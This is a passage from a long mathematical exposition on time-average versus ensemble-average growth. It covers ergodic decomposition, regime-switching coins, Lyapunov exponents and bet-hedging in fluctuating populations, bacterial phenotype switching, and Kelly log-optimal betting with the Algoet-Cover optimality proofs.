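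A growth rate is the time average of one observable, and it can exist when other time averages do not. Suppose every toss is fair, but the tosses are divided into regimes, each twice as long as the last, and in every other regime each even-numbered toss copies the toss before it. Average log growth still converges to −0.053. The frequency of two heads in a row keeps oscillating between about 0.29 and 0.33, so the process is not asymptotically mean stationary. For the long-run growth rate alone to exist, it is enough that the variance condition holds and the running mean of expected log growth converges.

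### Ergodic decomposition

The ergodic decomposition theorem states that every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic processes, called its ergodic components. Each history follows one component, chosen at random at the start, and its time averages converge to the expected values within that component. The limits can therefore differ between histories, as they do under the hidden bias.

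In the hidden-bias example, the components are the two coins, each with a weight of one half. There can be infinitely many components, for example if the dealer draws the chance of heads from a continuous range. The lecture notes *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* compare components to basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead a physical system to the same long-run behaviour. The initial probabilities determine only the weight of each basin, which is the probability that a history starts there.

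Von Neumann first proved the theorem for stationary processes. Schönhuth extended it to all asymptotically mean stationary processes whose values lie in a suitably regular space, a condition that real-valued sequences meet. Each such process is a mixture of ergodic processes that are themselves asymptotically mean stationary. A process can therefore combine drift with a hidden choice. For example, if a dealer picked one of two coins, each with its own transient, every history would still have a long-run rate, but that rate would depend on the coin picked.

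Schönhuth also prefers the weaker property to stationarity because it survives conditioning. For players of the hidden-bias game whose first toss was heads, the process isn't stationary, because the first toss is certain and the later ones are not. It is still asymptotically mean stationary with the same two components, but the coin with a 0.7 chance of heads now has weight 7/11. Expected log growth in later rounds rises from −0.007 to +0.031, although neither coin has changed. Researchers who follow only early winners can therefore find a positive average and mistake it for an improvement in the game.

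In the theory, a history's component never changes, but a regime that outlasts the data looks the same as a permanent component. A player who has seen 500 tosses of the 0.7 coin can't tell from them whether the dealer will switch coins at round 10,000.

### Stating a long-run claim

As with the two-regime coin, the long-run growth rate of the game with falling odds would depend only on what happens after round 1,000. A reported growth rate should therefore include its time horizon and, for a drifting process, both the first and last rounds.

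When a claim is about the limit, upper and lower limits are safer than a single number. *The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem* defines them for any observable as the highest and lowest values to which its time average keeps returning. They exist, possibly as infinite values, even when the average does not converge. In the doubling regimes they are +0.0176 and −0.0176. Reporting the midpoint, zero, as the long-run rate would hide the swings in wealth. Algoet and Cover use an upper limit for the same reason when they compare betting strategies without assuming anything about the market's probabilities.

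The term "average growth rate" is also ambiguous without a label. At round 750 of the falling odds, it could mean the current expected log growth (−0.076), the mean of expected log growth since the start (+0.028) or the rate at which expected wealth has grown (about 0.12 nats per round). If the process may have several components, the long-run rate is random, and any claim about it should include the share of histories in which each value occurs.

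Whether a time average shows growth can even depend on the unit of time. A proof in *Asymptotic mean stationarity and absolute continuity of point process distributions* (2013) converts averages per event into averages per unit of clock time, using the fact that the mean gap between events converges to a positive limit. Without such a limit, the conversion can fail. A bettor who gains 0.03 nats per bet, but waits one day before the second bet, two days before the third and so on, has a long-run growth rate of 0.03 nats per bet and zero per day.

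## Persistent regimes and populations in changing environments

Odds can change without drifting in one direction. Wet and dry years tend to come in runs, as do rising and falling markets. If the rules for switching between such regimes stay fixed, the process can still be stationary and ergodic. In that case, a player's average log growth converges to its expected value by Birkhoff's theorem. In the coin game, the length of the runs doesn't affect that value, but it strongly affects expected wealth and how long the average takes to converge.

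### A coin that repeats itself

Suppose the factors are still 1.5 and 0.6, but each round repeats the previous round's factor with probability p and switches with probability 1 − p. Both factors are equally likely in the first round. With p = 0.5 this is the fair coin, and with p = 0.9 a run of one factor lasts ten rounds on average. The rules treat the two factors alike, so for any p below 1 each comes up in half the rounds in the long run. The time-average growth rate therefore stays at ½ ln 0.9 = −0.0527 nats per round.

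Expected wealth does depend on p. Let A(n) be the part of expected wealth after n rounds that comes from histories whose latest factor was 1.5, and B(n) the part from histories whose latest factor was 0.6. Then

A(n + 1) = 1.5 × [p A(n) + (1 − p) B(n)]

B(n + 1) = 0.6 × [(1 − p) A(n) + p B(n)].

After many rounds the ratio of A to B settles down, and each round multiplies both by the same number λ. This is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix weighted by the two factors. Replacing the left-hand sides with λA(n) and λB(n), and then eliminating A and B, gives

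λ² − 2.1p λ + 0.9 (2p − 1) = 0.

At p = 0.5 the last term vanishes and λ is 1.05, as before. At p = 0.9 the larger root is 1.361.

| Chance of repeating | Average run | Time-average growth rate | Growth factor of expected wealth | Ensemble-average growth rate | Variance of log wealth, relative to the fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.053 | 0.960 | −0.041 | 1/9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.053 | 1.050 | +0.049 | 1 |
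| 0.7 | 3.3 | −0.053 | 1.160 | +0.148 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.053 | 1.361 | +0.308 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −0.053 | 1.485 | +0.395 | 99 |

After 100 rounds with p = 0.9, expected wealth is about 15 trillion times the starting stake, compared with 131 times for the fair coin. Median wealth is about 0.5% of the stake in both games. The difference in expected wealth comes from long winning runs. A run of 1.5s continues with probability 0.9, so the contribution of unbroken runs to expected wealth grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 per round, close to the overall factor of 1.361. For the fair coin, the same product is 0.75. If p is 0, the factors alternate strictly, every pair of rounds multiplies wealth by 0.9, and the gap between the two growth rates disappears.

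The variances in the last column come from the correlation between rounds. Log growth in each round is −0.0527 plus or minus 0.458. Two neighbouring rounds have the same sign with probability p and opposite signs with probability 1 − p, so their correlation is ρ = 2p − 1, and rounds k apart have correlation ρᵏ. Over many rounds, the variance of log wealth grows per round by

0.458² × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = 0.458² × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 0.458² × p/(1 − p).

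At p = 0.9 the last fraction is 9, so a player needs about 2,700 rounds rather than 300 before the measured growth rate is two standard errors from zero. After 100 rounds, roughly one player in three is ahead, compared with 14% for the fair coin. But the gap between the two growth rates is only 3.6 times as wide, because no history can gain more than 0.405 nats per round.

### Populations with several kinds of member

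A living population usually has members of several kinds, such as seeds and plants, or growing and dormant cells. The numbers of each kind form a vector x, and each year's conditions form a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the number of members of kind i next year for each member of kind j this year. After n years the population is a product of matrices applied to the starting vector:

x(n) = A(n − 1) × … × A(1) × A(0) × x(0).

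Logarithms no longer turn this product into a sum of separate yearly terms, because each year's effect depends on the mix left by earlier years. For example, a population might have two kinds of member, with half of each kind surviving each year. In wet years, every member of the second kind also produces two of the first, and in dry years, every member of the first kind produces two of the second. The population would eventually halve every year if all years were wet or all were dry, but it grows by a factor of 2.12 a year if wet and dry years alternate.

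The order of wet and dry years affects growth even when half the years are wet. If wet and dry years strictly alternate, the growth rate is +0.75 nats a year. It is about +0.27 if each year is independently wet or dry with equal probability, and about −0.37 if each year repeats the last year's weather with probability 0.9. Persistence can therefore turn growth into decline here, although it did not change the time-average growth rate in the coin game.

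The recent preprint *Non-ergodicity in ecology and evolution* concludes that autocorrelated environmental variation, in which good or bad conditions tend to persist, does not average out in time, and that one therefore can't find a genotype's fitness by averaging over environments. The first claim is not true in general, because the repeating coin's log growth does average out, only more slowly. The second claim holds for populations like the wet-and-dry one, where fitness depends on the sequence of environments.

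### Lyapunov exponents

The long-run growth rate of such a population is its Lyapunov exponent,

a = limit of (1/n) × ln [total population after n years].

Three theorems establish when this limit exists and what determines it. Harry Furstenberg and Harry Kesten proved in 1960 that if the matrices form a stationary and ergodic sequence, the logarithm of the product's norm, divided by n, converges to a single number with probability one. The norm measures a matrix's size and can be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The theorem also requires the positive part of the logarithm of each matrix's norm to have a finite expected value. A random sequence of environments that meets these conditions therefore has a single growth rate, even though that rate isn't obviously the average of any yearly quantity.

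John Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem of 1968 explains why. A quantity is subadditive if, when a stretch of time is split in two, its value for the whole never exceeds the sum of its values for the parts. The logarithm of a product's size is subadditive because the size of a product is at most the product of its factors' sizes. Kingman showed that in a stationary and ergodic setting, the per-round average of any subadditive quantity converges, under a similar condition on its expected value. The limit is the greatest lower bound of the expected per-round averages over all numbers of rounds. Each expected average is therefore an upper bound on the exponent, which is useful because exact formulas are rare.

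Also in 1968, Valery Oseledets described how long-run growth depends on the starting mixture. A population with d kinds of member has up to d exponents, and nearly every starting mixture grows at the largest. Consider two strains that never turn into each other, one following the fair coin and the other growing by 2% every year. Their exponents are −0.053 and +0.020. Any mixture of the two grows at +0.020 in the long run, and only a population made up entirely of the first strain declines. If every kind of member eventually gives rise to every other kind, as in most age-structured populations, all starting mixtures normally grow at the largest exponent.

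When the environment follows a Markov chain, meaning that its next state depends only on the current one, the largest exponent varies smoothly with the population's vital rates and the chain's probabilities. *Derivatives of the stochastic growth rate* (Steinsaltz, Tuljapurkar and Horvitz, 2011) studies how sensitive the exponent is to each.

Shripad Tuljapurkar found a widely used approximation in 1982. *Stochasticity*, a course chapter from the University of Oslo, gives it in the following form:

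a ≈ ln λ − (1/2λ²) × Σ s(ij) s(kl) Cov[A(ij), A(kl)].

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average matrix, and s(ij) is the sensitivity of λ to a small change in the entry in row i and column j. The sum runs over all pairs of entries. Variation reduces long-run growth most when it affects the entries to which λ is most sensitive. Ecologists have often observed that these vital rates vary little from year to year, a pattern they call demographic buffering. According to the chapter, part of this pattern may be a mathematical constraint, since a survival probability that averages close to 1 has little room to vary.

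For a population with only one kind of member, the approximation reduces to ln λ − σ²/(2λ²). For the fair coin this gives −0.043, compared with the true −0.053. The approximation is less accurate for the wet-and-dry population with independent years. One birth rate is high exactly when the other is low, so the variances and covariances cancel, and the formula gives +0.41 instead of about +0.27. The approximation assumes small fluctuations, which is not the case here.

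This version also treats years as independent, an assumption that matters more for some natural populations than for others. In *Temporal autocorrelation and stochastic population growth*, Tuljapurkar and Haridas (2006) tested a formula for Markovian environments on two examples based on field data. They found that correlation between years has a sizeable effect on structured populations, often larger than that of the variance between years. However, the effect is almost negligible for some mammal populations, and it generally becomes substantial only when conditions persist for a long time.

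### Mean size, typical size and extinction

*On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) brought the distinction between average and typical growth into ecology. Its model has independent years and only one kind of member, which makes it the coin game with population in place of wealth. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) repeats one of its examples, in which a population each year grows by a factor of 1.1 with probability 0.9 and shrinks to 0.3 of its size with probability 0.1. Expected size rises by 2% a year, but expected log growth is 0.9 ln 1.1 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.035. After a century the expected population is about seven times its starting size, while the typical one has shrunk to about 3%. Nine years in ten are good, so the population could easily look healthy in a short record.

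Probabilists were studying the same problem with branching processes, models in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring. Keiding (1974) reviewed both fields and found that they had developed almost independently. In both, whether a population can escape extinction depends on the expected logarithm of its growth factor, not on the expected factor itself.

The sign of expected log growth determines whether extinction is certain, but not how soon it comes. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations counted in whole individuals, starting at 100. They kept the geometric mean growth factor at 0.95, so every population would eventually go extinct, and varied the size of the fluctuations. Populations with larger fluctuations were more likely to be alive after 100 generations. A population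 in long-run decline needs unusually high growth to survive to a given date, and larger fluctuations make such growth more likely.

Longer runs of good and bad years also widen the fluctuations, but a long bad run can be fatal before good years return. In the model in *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment*, short harsh periods end before the population can die out, but sufficiently long ones are certain to kill it. A growth rate calculated for infinitely divisible populations doesn't account for this risk, because a million bacteria can recover from a 99.99% loss, while the same loss would wipe out 100 birds.

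### Seeds that wait

Organisms can reduce the damage from bad years by giving up some growth in good ones. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil, where some die. He derived the germination fraction that maximizes the long-term growth rate for any probability distribution of seed yield.

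Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, a germinating seed produces four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, the seed bank is multiplied by 4g + 0.9(1 − g) in a good year and by 0.9(1 − g) in a bad one.

| Fraction germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Mean factor | Time-average growth rate |
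| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.81 | 1.01 | −0.010 |
| 0.355 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.29 | +0.075 |
| 0.50 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 | +0.049 |
| 0.70 | 3.07 | 0.27 | 1.67 | −0.094 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | minus infinity |

The mean growth factor is highest when every seed germinates, but then the first bad year wipes out the population. Setting the derivative of expected log growth to zero gives 3.1/(0.9 + 3.1g) = 1/(1 − g), so expected log growth is highest when a fraction g = 0.355 of the seeds germinates. The dormant seeds are like the part of a gambler's wealth that isn't bet.

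Biologists call this bet-hedging. It lowers the mean but reduces the variance enough to raise the time-average growth rate. *Stochasticity* distinguishes two forms. In conservative bet-hedging, every offspring follows a safe course, as when a bird lays fewer eggs than would be best in an average year. Diversifying bet-hedgers, such as Cohen's plant, produce offspring that respond differently to the same conditions.

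The best degree of hedging can depend on the time horizon. Okabe and colleagues simulated organisms that divide their offspring between a steady habitat, where the population multiplies by 0.98 each year, and a risky one, where it multiplies by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the third. Sending about 85% of offspring to the risky habitat maximises long-run growth. The share that gave the best chance of survival was also intermediate, but it depended on the number of generations considered.

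### Shared and individual risk

Hedging matters most for risks that affect the whole population at once. Sober compares three types of organism that each average two offspring. Type A always has two. In each generation, either all members of type B have one or all have three, with equal probability. Each member of type C has one or three, depending on its own coin toss.

Type B's growth factor is 1 or 3, so its time-average growth rate is ½ ln 3 = 0.549, against ln 2 = 0.693 for type A. A larger population doesn't narrow the difference. For type C, the good and bad luck of N parents partly cancels within each generation, and the growth rate is close to

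ln 2 − 1/(8N).

With 100 parents the loss is about 0.001 nats. Pooling helps players with independent coins for the same reason, but here nobody needs to arrange the pooling, because the lucky parents' offspring fill the places that the unlucky parents leave empty.

For a large population, the general rule is to average offspring numbers over individuals within each year, take the logarithm, and then average over years. The first average removes individual risk, but shared risk remains when the logarithm is taken.

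Sober describes Gillespie's analysis of competing types in a population of fixed size N. Gillespie found that individual risk lowers a type's fitness below its mean offspring number by about σ²/N, where σ² is the variance in offspring number. Sober concludes from this that fitness in this sense can't be a disposition of the organism alone, since N describes the population and need not affect how any organism reproduces.

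Movement can also turn shared risk into individual risk. Okabe and colleagues note that survival improves markedly if members scatter to places with different histories. The chance that all 100 founders' lines die out is one line's chance raised to the hundredth power only if the lines face separate environments. Persistent local conditions can then help a population survive. According to *Survival induced by short-scale autocorrelations in birth-death-diffusion models with negative growth*, if local growth rates never change, large enough differences between places ensure that a spreading population survives even when average growth is negative, because members in good places multiply faster than they leave. If the rates have no correlation over time, the population survives only if average growth is positive.

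Another case study in *Non-ergodicity in ecology and evolution* considers a population divided into groups, where evolution within a typical group can differ from evolution in the population as a whole. The preprint argues that this difference is enough for cooperation to arise and persist even though it disadvantages the cooperator. The remaining case study examines individual luck in small populations, where the long-run growth rate depends partly on the starting number. Individual risk is negligible in a large population but matters for new mutations, because each one starts in a single organism. The study defines an establishment threshold, the number of mutants above which a typical mutant population begins to grow.

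### Switching at random or sensing the change

Some bacteria hedge by switching at random between forms. A few cells in a colony may grow slowly but tolerate antibiotics, and their descendants can switch back. Kardar (2006), in a commentary for physicists, compares this with diversifying a stock portfolio. Keeping the slower cells reduces the colony's growth, a "diversity cost", but helps the colony when conditions change.

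Kussell and Leibler (2005) calculated the best switching rate. In their model, each environment favours one form, and the colony's long-run growth rate is the Lyapunov exponent of a random product of matrices. The exponent has a simple formula if regimes last long enough for the mix of cells to settle before each change.

Consider two environments that alternate, each lasting a time τ on average. The favoured form grows faster than the other by Δ, and cells switch form at a rate H, much smaller than Δ. During a regime, switching drains the favoured form at rate H, which costs Hτ nats. It also maintains a share of about H/Δ of the other form. When the environment changes, that small group has to take over the colony. Cells that switch after the change roughly double its effective size, to 2H/Δ, so the delay costs about ln(Δ/2H). The total cost per regime is

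Hτ + ln(Δ/2H).

The derivative of the cost with respect to H is τ − 1/H, so the cost is lowest at H = 1/τ, where the switching rate equals the rate at which the environment changes. With more than two environments, the best rate of switching from form j to form i is the probability that environment i follows environment j, divided by the average duration of environment j. Kardar notes that Thattai and van Oudenaarden reached a similar conclusion numerically in 2004.

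With Δ = 1 per hour and regimes of 100 hours, the best rate is 1% per hour, and the total loss is about 4.9 nats per regime. A rate ten times too low raises the loss to 6.3 nats, and one ten times too high raises it to 11.6. In this limit, growth depends on the average regime length but not on how much the lengths vary.

A cell could instead detect the change and respond to it. This removes the diversity cost but requires sensory machinery, which slows growth by some amount c at all times. Sensing is better if

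c < (1/τ) × [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H(m)) + I],

where H(m) is the rate at which cells respond and I is the entropy of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable the next regime is. It is zero if two environments simply alternate, and ln 4 = 1.39 nats if four are equally likely to come next. With 100-hour regimes, two environments and H(m) = 1 per hour, a sensor is worth having if it costs less than 0.042 nats per hour. With 1,000-hour regimes the limit falls to 0.0065, because the cell pays for the sensor all the time but seldom uses it. Random switching is therefore better when changes are rare.

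It also requires a large colony. Slower cells may be as rare as one in a million, so a colony of a thousand would often have none when the environment changed.

### When the climate has a trend

The theorems of Furstenberg and Kesten, Kingman, and Oseledets assume stationarity. Kingman's proof compares one block of years with later blocks of the same length, which works because the blocks have the same probabilities. If the sequence is stationary but not ergodic, the exponent still exists but can differ between histories.

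The theorems' conclusions still hold under some forms of non-stationarity, such as regular seasons. If every matrix is invertible, leaving out the first year changes the size of the product by at most a fixed factor, which does not affect the long-run growth rate. The argument for asymptotically mean stationary processes then carries over, provided their stationary mean meets the theorems' conditions.

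No such guarantee holds in a warming climate while the trend continues. Suppose Cohen's plant keeps germinating 35.5% of its seeds while good years become rarer. If the probability of a good year is q, expected log growth is 1.237q − 0.544, which is negative once q falls below 0.44. If q starts at 0.5 and drops by 0.001 a year, expected log growth turns negative after about 60 years. By year 100 it is −0.049, although its average over the century is still +0.013. Even a plant that had adjusted its germination perfectly would have an expected log growth of −0.029 by then.

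The weak ergodic theorem of demography does not require a stationary environment. It states that two populations with different age structures converge to the same structure if they experience the same sequence of birth and death rates, whatever trend the sequence has, under mild conditions on those rates. The two populations then grow at the same rate each year, even if that rate keeps changing.

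Organisms with inherited hedging strategies are more exposed because natural selection has fitted these strategies to past conditions. If regimes shortened from 100 hours to 10, bacteria that still switched at 1% per hour would lose more than one nat per regime compared with bacteria that switched at the new best rate. Selection could eventually correct the rate, but only if the new pattern lasted long enough.

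## Log-optimal betting without stationarity

A bettor can hold back part of their wealth, as Cohen's plant holds back seeds, and can also adjust the stake before every round as the odds change. Log-optimal betting means choosing each stake to maximise expected log growth, given everything known at the time. Its central guarantee holds even if the odds keep changing indefinitely.

### The best stake in the coin game

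Suppose the player stakes a fraction f of their wealth on each toss and keeps the rest as cash. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. For a fair coin, expected log growth is

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

It is highest where 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 0.25. This is the Kelly stake.

| Share of wealth staked | Factor on heads | Factor on tails | Ensemble-average growth rate | Time-average growth rate |
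| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.96 | +0.0050 | +0.0040 |
| 25% | 1.125 | 0.90 | +0.0124 | +0.0062 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.80 | +0.0247 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.375 | 0.70 | +0.0368 | −0.0191 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.60 | +0.0488 | −0.0527 |

A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round gains about 0.6% per round in a game that ruins anyone who stakes everything. The ensemble-average growth rate rises with the stake, so a player who wanted to maximize expected wealth would stake everything.

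Small advantages produce very slow growth. *Super-Replication of the Best Pairs Trade in Hindsight* (2018) gives the example of an even-money bet that wins 50.5% of the time. The Kelly stake is 1% of wealth and the growth rate is 0.005% per hand, so doubling the money takes about 14,000 hands.

If heads has probability p, the same calculation gives a stake of 4.5p − 2 when p is between 4/9 and 2/3. The player should stake nothing when p is below that range and everything when it is above. The best stake is sensitive to drift in p, rising from 25% to 70% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

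### What wrong beliefs cost

Kelly's own setting was a horse race. Suppose m horses run, each pays m times the stake if it wins, and the bettor divides all their wealth among them. If the bettor puts a fraction b(j) on horse j, which wins with probability p(j), expected log growth is the sum of p(j) ln[m b(j)] over the horses. This equals

ln m − H(p) − D(p‖b).

Here the entropy H(p) is minus the sum of p(j) ln p(j) and measures how uncertain the race is. The relative entropy D(p‖b) is the sum of p(j) ln[p(j)/b(j)], which is zero if the bets match the probabilities and positive otherwise.

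The best plan is therefore to bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, which gives a growth rate of ln m − H(p). A bettor who believes the probabilities are q will bet q, and their wealth will grow more slowly by D(p‖q) nats per race. Iyengar and Cover (2000), in *Growth Optimal Investment in Horse Race Markets with Costs*, let each horse have a different payoff. This replaces ln m with the average logarithm of the payoffs but leaves the best bets unchanged.

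In a two-horse race at even money, suppose the favourite wins 60% of the time. A bettor who knows this gains 0.020 nats per race. One who thinks the favourite wins 70% of the time makes 0.023 nats less than that, which more than wipes out the gain. For small errors the loss is roughly (p − q)²/[2p(1 − p)], where p is the true probability and q is the bettor's estimate, so halving the error cuts the loss by three quarters. If the two horses swap form and the informed bettor fails to notice, the loss is 0.081 nats per race, four times what a bettor who knew about the swap would gain.

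The coin game with cash is a horse race in disguise. A player who believes that heads has probability q, and stakes 4.5q − 2, multiplies their wealth by 2.25q on heads and by 1.8(1 − q) on tails. These are the results of betting q on heads at a payoff of 2.25 and 1 − q on tails at 1.8. Provided the stake is between 0 and 1, expected log growth is

D(p‖4/9) − D(p‖q),

where each D compares two chances of heads. At 4/9 the coin has no expected profit. The first term is the value of the true odds being better than that, and the second is the cost of the player's mistaken belief.

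In the earlier game, where the chance of heads fell from 0.7 to 0.4 over 1,000 rounds, a typical player who staked everything lost 7 nats. A player who knew the odds before each toss would stake everything for about 111 rounds, gradually reduce the stake, and stop betting after about round 851, with a typical gain of about 37 nats. If their knowledge of the odds were always 100 rounds out of date, they would gain only about 1.4 nats less. Someone who knows the recent odds exactly loses little to slow drift, because the loss depends on the square of the error in the odds.

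### A guarantee for any sequence of odds

The horse race shows that log-optimal bets have the highest expected log growth in each round. In *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, Algoet and Cover prove something stronger about realised wealth, which they call the asymptotic optimality principle. Let S*(n) be the wealth of a log-optimal bettor after n rounds, and S(n) that of any rival with the same information. Both start with one unit. Then, with probability one,

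lim sup (1/n) ln[S(n)/S*(n)] ≤ 0.

For any fixed ε > 0, the rival is ahead by a factor of exp(εn) or more in only finitely many rounds n.

The proof begins with a single round. Let r* be the log-optimal bettor's growth factor and r the rival's. If the log-optimal bettor moved a small fraction λ of their wealth into the rival's portfolio, their log growth would change by

ln[1 + λ(r/r* − 1)].

For small λ the expected change is about λ(E[r/r*] − 1). It can't be positive, since the original portfolio already had the highest expected log growth. Therefore

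E[r/r* given the past] ≤ 1.

This is the Kuhn-Tucker condition. The converse also holds because expected log growth is a concave function of the portfolio, so a portfolio that no small change can improve is optimal.

With a fair coin, the growth factor of a rival who stakes everything is 1.5/1.125 = 4/3 times the log-optimal bettor's on heads and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 times on tails, and these ratios average 1. For a rival who holds only cash, the ratios are 8/9 and 10/9, which also average 1. The average can be below 1 if the log-optimal bettor's stake is already at a limit. For example, when heads has probability 0.7, the best stake is 100% and the ratio for cash averages 0.967.

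Now consider the ratio of the two fortunes, R(n) = S(n)/S*(n). Each round multiplies it by a new r/r*, whose expected value given the past is at most 1. The expected value of the next ratio is therefore never higher than the present one. Probabilists call such a process a supermartingale. Since R starts at 1,

E[R(n)] ≤ 1 for every n.

Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative, then limits the chance of a large lead. The probability that R(n) is at least c is no more than 1/c. Setting c = exp(εn) gives

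P[R(n) ≥ exp(εn)] ≤ exp(−εn).

These probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability one the rival leads by exp(εn) only finitely often. Since ε was arbitrary, the principle follows.

Iyengar and Cover prove the bound on the expected ratio differently. Suppose some rival strategy had an expected ratio above 1 after n rounds. A bettor could then put a tiny share of the initial money into that strategy, run the log-optimal strategy with the rest, and add up the two accounts at the end. For a small enough share, this combination would have a higher expected log wealth than the log-optimal strategy, which is impossible.

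The argument does not depend on how the odds in one round relate to those in the next, so the published abstract describes the result as having "no restrictions on the distribution of the market process". In the doubling regimes, where the chance of heads alternates between 0.615 and 0.5, a log-optimal player stakes about 77% of their wealth in the good regimes and 25% in the fair ones. The player's average growth rate never converges and keeps oscillating between about 0.024 and 0.041 nats per round, but no rival with the same information can keep beating that rate by a fixed amount per round.

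### What the bound means after finitely many rounds

The bound on the expected ratio holds at every finite time, so it is useful even to players who bet for only a short time. Algoet and Cover also show that the chance of a rival ever being ahead by a factor of c or more is at most 1/c. For example, a rival has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming 100 times as rich as the log-optimal bettor, however long they play.

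A rival can still be ahead of the log-optimal player more often than not, even though the expected ratio is at most 1. Suppose a rival in the fair coin game stakes everything until they have more money than the log-optimal player, and then copies that player's bets. After five tosses, this rival is ahead with probability 11/16. The expected ratio is still exactly 1, because a rival who loses all five tosses has only 13% of the log-optimal player's wealth.

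The log-optimal bettor does not have the highest expected wealth either. After 100 fair tosses, their expected wealth is about 3.5, compared with 131 for a bettor who stakes everything on each toss. The higher figure comes from lucky histories, but the log-optimal bettor also does well in those, so they count for less in the ratio of the two bettors' wealth. In the median history, the all-in bettor has about 0.3% of the log-optimal bettor's wealth.

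### What stationarity adds

The principle ranks strategies but doesn't imply that the best strategy's growth rate converges, or even that it is positive. If heads always had probability 0.4, the log-optimal player would keep everything in cash and have a growth rate of zero.

The long-run growth rate converges only if the odds have some regularity. Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that log-optimal investment is asymptotically optimal when returns are independent and follow the same discrete distribution in every round. The log-optimal portfolio is then the same in every round, so the log returns are independent and identically distributed, and their average converges to the expected log return by the law of large numbers.

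Stationary returns that depend on the past are harder to handle. The bettor has seen nine results before round 10 and 999 before round 1,000, so the rule that turns past results into a portfolio keeps changing. The bettor's log growth per round isn't a stationary sequence, even though the returns are, so Birkhoff's theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

Algoet and Cover get around this by bounding the bettor's growth rate between those of two imaginary bettors. The first remembers only the last k rounds. After a short start-up period, this bettor always applies the same rule to the same length of history, so their log growth is stationary and ergodic, and by Birkhoff's theorem they have a growth rate W(k). The second knows the infinite past, as though the game had always been running, and has a growth rate W(∞) for the same reason.

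The real bettor knows at least as much as the forgetful one, so by the optimality principle the real bettor's long-run growth is at least W(k). The bettor with the infinite past knows more, so the real bettor's long-run growth is at most W(∞). As k increases, W(k) rises to W(∞), because the forecasts based on k past rounds converge to those based on the whole past. The real bettor's growth rate therefore converges to W(∞). If the process is ergodic, W(∞) is the same in every history.

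For the coin that repeats its last result with probability 0.9, the two bounds meet at k = 1. A player who ignores the past sees a fair coin and stakes 25% of their wealth, which grows at 0.006 nats per round. A player who remembers the last toss stakes everything after heads and nothing after tails, and their wealth grows at 0.157 nats per round. Remembering earlier tosses doesn't increase growth further, because the next toss depends only on the last one. If the odds depended on a hidden regime instead, each additional round of memory could help a little.

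Algoet and Cover use the same sandwich argument in a companion paper to prove the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem, a basic result of information theory. The theorem says that in a stationary and ergodic process with finitely many possible outcomes, the probability of the observed sequence shrinks at a constant exponential rate, called the entropy rate. If every winning horse pays m for 1, a proportional bettor's wealth after n races is mⁿ times the probability of the observed sequence of winners, so the growth rate is ln m minus the entropy rate.

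### Markets with hidden types or early drift

Theorem 8 of the investment paper extends the result to markets that are stationary but not ergodic. The log-optimal bettor still has a long-run growth rate, though it can differ between histories. It is the same rate they would have had if they had known at the start which ergodic component they were in. In the hidden-bias game, where a dealer picks a coin with a 0.7 or a 0.4 chance of heads, the log-optimal player begins by staking 47.5%. As the tosses reveal the coin, the stake moves to 100% if it is the 0.7 coin, for a long-run rate of +0.131, or to zero if it is the 0.4 coin, for a rate of 0.

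The theorem also covers asymptotically mean stationary markets, whose event probabilities settle down when averaged over time. Here Algoet and Cover need an extra condition, that early losses be recoverable. Formally, there must be an early stretch of k(n) rounds, with k(n) growing without limit but k(n)/n tending to zero, such that

(1/n) ln S*(k(n)) → 0.

The wealth at the end of this stretch then has no effect on the long-run rate. The coin game always meets the condition because no toss can change log wealth by more than 0.511. If the early stretch is the first √n rounds, it changes the average by at most 0.511/√n. The condition fails if every available asset might become worthless before the market settles.

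The proof is another sandwich argument. For the lower bound, an imaginary bettor copies the log-optimal bettor for k rounds, then bets as if the stationary mean were the true distribution, using only the last k results. The upper bound comes from a bettor who knows the infinite past under the stationary mean, but this establishes the bound only under the stationary mean's probabilities. Extending it to the actual market requires that the long-run rate not depend on the early rounds, which recoverability ensures.

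For the seasonal coin, whose chance of heads alternates between 0.6 and 0.5, the theorem gives a growth rate of 0.027, the mean of the best rates in the two seasons. If the chance of heads converges quickly from 0.7 to 0.5, the rate is the fair coin's 0.006. If it converges slowly, as 0.5 + 0.2/√k, the process is not asymptotically mean stationary and the theorem doesn't apply. The rate is still 0.006, by the strong law for changing chances, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

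### What the bettor has to know

The optimality principle places no restriction on the outcome probabilities, but it assumes that the bettor knows, before each round, the probability of every outcome given the past. In a non-stationary environment, this includes knowing when a regime has ended, or at least the exact chance that it has. Few real bettors know anything like this, and estimating the probabilities while they change is a separate problem.

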